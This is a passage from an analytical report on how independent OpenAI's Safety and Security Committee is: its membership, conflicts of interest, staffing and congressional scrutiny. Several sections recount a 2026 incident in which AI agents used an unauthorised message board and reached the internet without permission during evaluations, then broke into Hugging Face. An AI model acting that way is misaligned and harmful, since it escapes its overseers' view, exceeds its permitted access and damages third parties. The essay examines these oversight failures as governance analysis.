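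The committee has one publicly reported task involving unreleased models. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face incident. That gives it a role after a failure, but doesn't show whether it can stop a training run before one happens.

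## How independent the committee is from OpenAI's management

The committee's members could oppose the company more easily if management had no power over their seats and they could learn what was happening inside the company without relying on management. Their seats are fairly well protected, but their independent access to information looks much weaker.

### Who sits on which board

No executive has sat on the committee since Altman left it in September 2024. Its members belong to the board that controls the company, so Altman cannot dismiss them on his own.

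Kolter has the most protected seat on the committee. Under paragraph 10 of the California memorandum, he has "full observation rights" at the company's board but is not a director. His main job is at a university. He also told O'Brien that the restructuring agreements largely confirm the committee's existing authority, which supports the case for independence. If he is right, OpenAI's board gave the committee its powers a year before two attorneys general required them.

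Critics first object that the Foundation's board and the company's board are nearly the same. Not For Private Gain, the campaign run by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, counted ten Foundation directors shortly before Christiano's appointment. All of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including the committee's other three members.

On safety matters, this overlap shouldn't matter much legally, since directors must consider only the mission in both roles. The restructuring agreements also require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The overlap matters more when someone has to decide whether a question is about safety. Not For Private Gain asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The overlap would also matter in a serious dispute, because if the committee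 asked the Foundation's board for support against the company, it would be asking mostly the company's own directors.

By the same count, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Of the six, only D'Angelo is on the committee. His company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its Poe platform. The complaint about commercial ties is therefore much stronger against the board than against the committee.

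Kolter isn't on that list, although he co-founded Gray Swan. The list doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever paid Gray Swan. If it has, and Kolter still has a stake in the firm, he would be overseeing one of its customers and might be reluctant to annoy OpenAI's managers. Even without a contract there is a milder conflict, because demand for Gray Swan's services would probably grow if AI companies had to do more robustness testing. That would tend to make Kolter ask for more testing, which is a less worrying bias for the chair of a safety committee.

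The usual remedy is for a director to disclose such an interest and stay out of decisions about the supplier. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't check whether Kolter would have to do this.

### The second nonprofit-only director

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name the second nonprofit-only director that paragraph 14 of the memorandum requires. OpenAI had not done so when Not For Private Gain wrote its report.

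Christiano's appointment on 9 September appears to meet this duty. The OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. That shouldn't disqualify him, because the memorandum gives Kolter observation rights too and still treats him as a nonprofit-only director. The announcement says the appointment builds on the October 2025 commitments but doesn't mention this one.

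If nobody else has joined or left, two of the committee's five members now sit only on the nonprofit's board. The other three, still a majority, sit on both boards.

Christiano also has a possible conflict of interest, because he is a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation has said publicly that he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role, which leaves him free to take part in the committee's decisions. The Foundation could easily publish a similar note about Kolter and Gray Swan.

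### Staff of its own

In November 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the new arrangements, particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff. He thought Kolter was a good choice for the job. OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin at home while preparing its defence against Musk, so his assessment was fairly generous. But he also warned that the commitments might be "just the words on paper".

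Calvin was one of five people who signed the Not For Private Gain report ten months later. The report welcomed Kolter's testimony about the two formal delay requests, but found no public evidence that the nonprofit had dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, as Kolter confirmed at the trial, and those it announced were mostly hired to run its grant programmes. The Foundation also had no chief executive.

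Every member of the committee is part-time. Somebody has to read incident reports between meetings and notice when a team's explanation has changed, and the members are unlikely to do much of that themselves.

Money can't be the obstacle, because the Foundation said in March that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Twenty specialists costing $1 million each would take 2 percent of that.

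The committee may have help despite the lack of public evidence. OpenAI may not have announced every hire, and the committee may be borrowing people from the company. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide the nonprofit with personnel and resources free of charge, under an agreement that OpenAI hasn't published. Not For Private Gain rated this commitment "potentially noncompliant".

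Staff borrowed from OpenAI would save the committee's members time, but the Foundation would do better to hire its own, because that would do more for the members' independence. A borrowed employee who spent six months checking the safety teams' evidence for the committee would presumably then go back to working with those teams or for their managers.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified on the same day as Kolter. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the nonprofit as an overseer.

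That reading is a little harsh, because the question was about research, and a nonprofit can oversee safety work without doing any itself. But Taylor was describing the nonprofit whose committee can halt OpenAI's releases, and he didn't mention that role. If Taylor, who chairs both boards, thinks of the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker, that would help explain why its first hires were grantmakers.

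Without staff, the committee depends heavily on evidence from the teams it oversees. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose what access the committee has to the company's technology. With direct access to a model and two or three engineers, the committee could repeat a test whose result it doubted. Otherwise it has to go back to the team that ran the test, which is roughly what Kolter described when he said the committee often asks for more data.

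OpenAI has also not confirmed that the unpublished contract behind the committee's approval right is in place. The company reportedly plans a stock-market listing for 2027 or sooner. That would make confirmation more pressing, since new shareholders would have a strong interest in knowing exactly which launches a nonprofit committee can hold up. The critics want OpenAI to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a listing.

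### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The events of summer 2026 show that warnings could spread slowly inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

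Agents then caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and within days the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

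The committee first appears in OpenAI's public account in a notice on 21 July, where OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on the new controls it was putting in place. Three days later, a spokesperson quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) said the company was conducting a review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee".

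Neither the July notice nor the longer account in August gives the date the committee first heard of the problem. Some OpenAI staff had seen a warning sign about eight weeks before the July notice. The committee may have learned of it at any point in those weeks, or only once the company knew about the attack.

There is no sign that management hid the message board from the committee. The leaders who ran the July response didn't know about it. That is still a problem for a committee that learns about the company through its managers, because even a completely honest briefing in early July would have left out the most important fact. Having its own staff with access to incident reports might have helped, but they might also have missed it. The people who saw the activity in May were much closer to it, and the warning still didn't reach the leaders who needed it.

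OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. Its August account doesn't mention the committee, so it is unclear whether the new rules require staff to inform Kolter or the other members.

The committee's role in the investigation is also hard to judge. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for 7 to 13 July. That week included the attack on Hugging Face but not the late-May sighting or the decision of 27 June, which would show why the warning failed to spread. OpenAI covered the earlier weeks in its own report.

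An overseer that wanted to know why the company had missed the signs would have had good reason to ask for a wider window, though a narrow one may have been more practical for a review that outsiders had to finish in about a month. The committee may have asked for a wider window and been refused, approved the narrow one, or never discussed it.

### Questions from Congress

In a letter to Altman on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played in overseeing the investigation and the work with outside auditors. He also asked whether the board or the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. He set a deadline of 24 September.

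A precise answer to the first question would give the date missing from OpenAI's published accounts. The question about recommendations is less useful because Blumenthal described the committee as a body that makes recommendations to the board, which was its role in the summer of 2024. OpenAI could truthfully answer that nobody had rejected a recommendation and still not disclose whether the committee had ever required anything.

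OpenAI's reply to another member of Congress suggests that a deadline doesn't guarantee a detailed answer. Representative Casar called OpenAI's 31 August letter about the incidents "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he requested. OpenAI had referred him to its blog post, a conference presentation and the outside assessments, all already public.

### A letter from fired staff

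In October the committee heard from people outside its usual chain of briefings. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies a week after the company fired them from its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. The three warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

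The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that OpenAI had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the firings to METR or the investigation. Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She blamed this on a permission that the IT department had failed to remove.

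Outsiders can't tell from the public statements which side is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, and three people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. Either way, if other safety staff become reluctant to speak up, the committee loses a source of information that doesn't depend on management. Some contact of this kind did exist, since Korbak and colleagues wrote that Balesni had talked to unnamed board members about his work on keeping models monitorable.

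The committee could respond by interviewing the three itself. It oversaw the investigation that two of them had worked on, so it would have good reason to ask what they had seen.

### Kolter's testimony and Christiano's statement

Kolter testified on 12 May that "it has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," according to KTVU.

The sentence covers only Kolter's experience, which began in August 2024 and consists largely of what the company brings to the committee. Commercial pressure often affects earlier decisions, such as a manager's choice of how long to test or whether to restart an evaluation after an outage. When the committee reviews a release, its members may see only the finished results.

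Not For Private Gain has since argued that the Hugging Face incident calls into question whether OpenAI puts safety first in practice. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the three fired employees had accused OpenAI of prioritising corporate interests over safety. In their letter to the committee, which is milder, they describe the Hugging Face investigation and the work with outside auditors as among their proudest achievements. OpenAI can also point to the training it paused after the break-in, at what it called significant cost.

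None of this shows that Kolter's testimony was wrong when he gave it. The first message on the agents' board dates from the day he testified, and OpenAI's staff did not notice the activity until two weeks later. It would be more useful to know whether he would say the same now.

On 10 September, 凤凰网 noted Kolter's silence about the incidents, and the press has apparently still not reported any statement from him. Legal advice may explain this, since Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement and lawyers often tell directors to keep quiet in that situation. The committee's confidentiality rules would also prevent him from describing its discussions, but they wouldn't obviously prevent him from saying whether the incident had changed his view of OpenAI's safeguards. He had talked about the committee's work in general terms in May.

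Christiano was much blunter when he joined. He wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates.

Kolter and Christiano could both be right. A company might sincerely put safety ahead of profit and still be on a dangerous course, because nobody knows how to align very capable systems and its competitors are moving just as fast. Christiano said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the issues. Kolter had spoken in May as a defence witness, after almost two years on the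 board, while Christiano wrote as a newcomer in September, after the break-in.

Even so, Christiano's appointment is some of the better evidence for the committee's independence. A board that wanted a compliant committee would probably not have chosen someone who was about to publish those numbers. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. But Christiano is one of five members, and he will depend on the same briefings as the others unless the committee gets its own staff.
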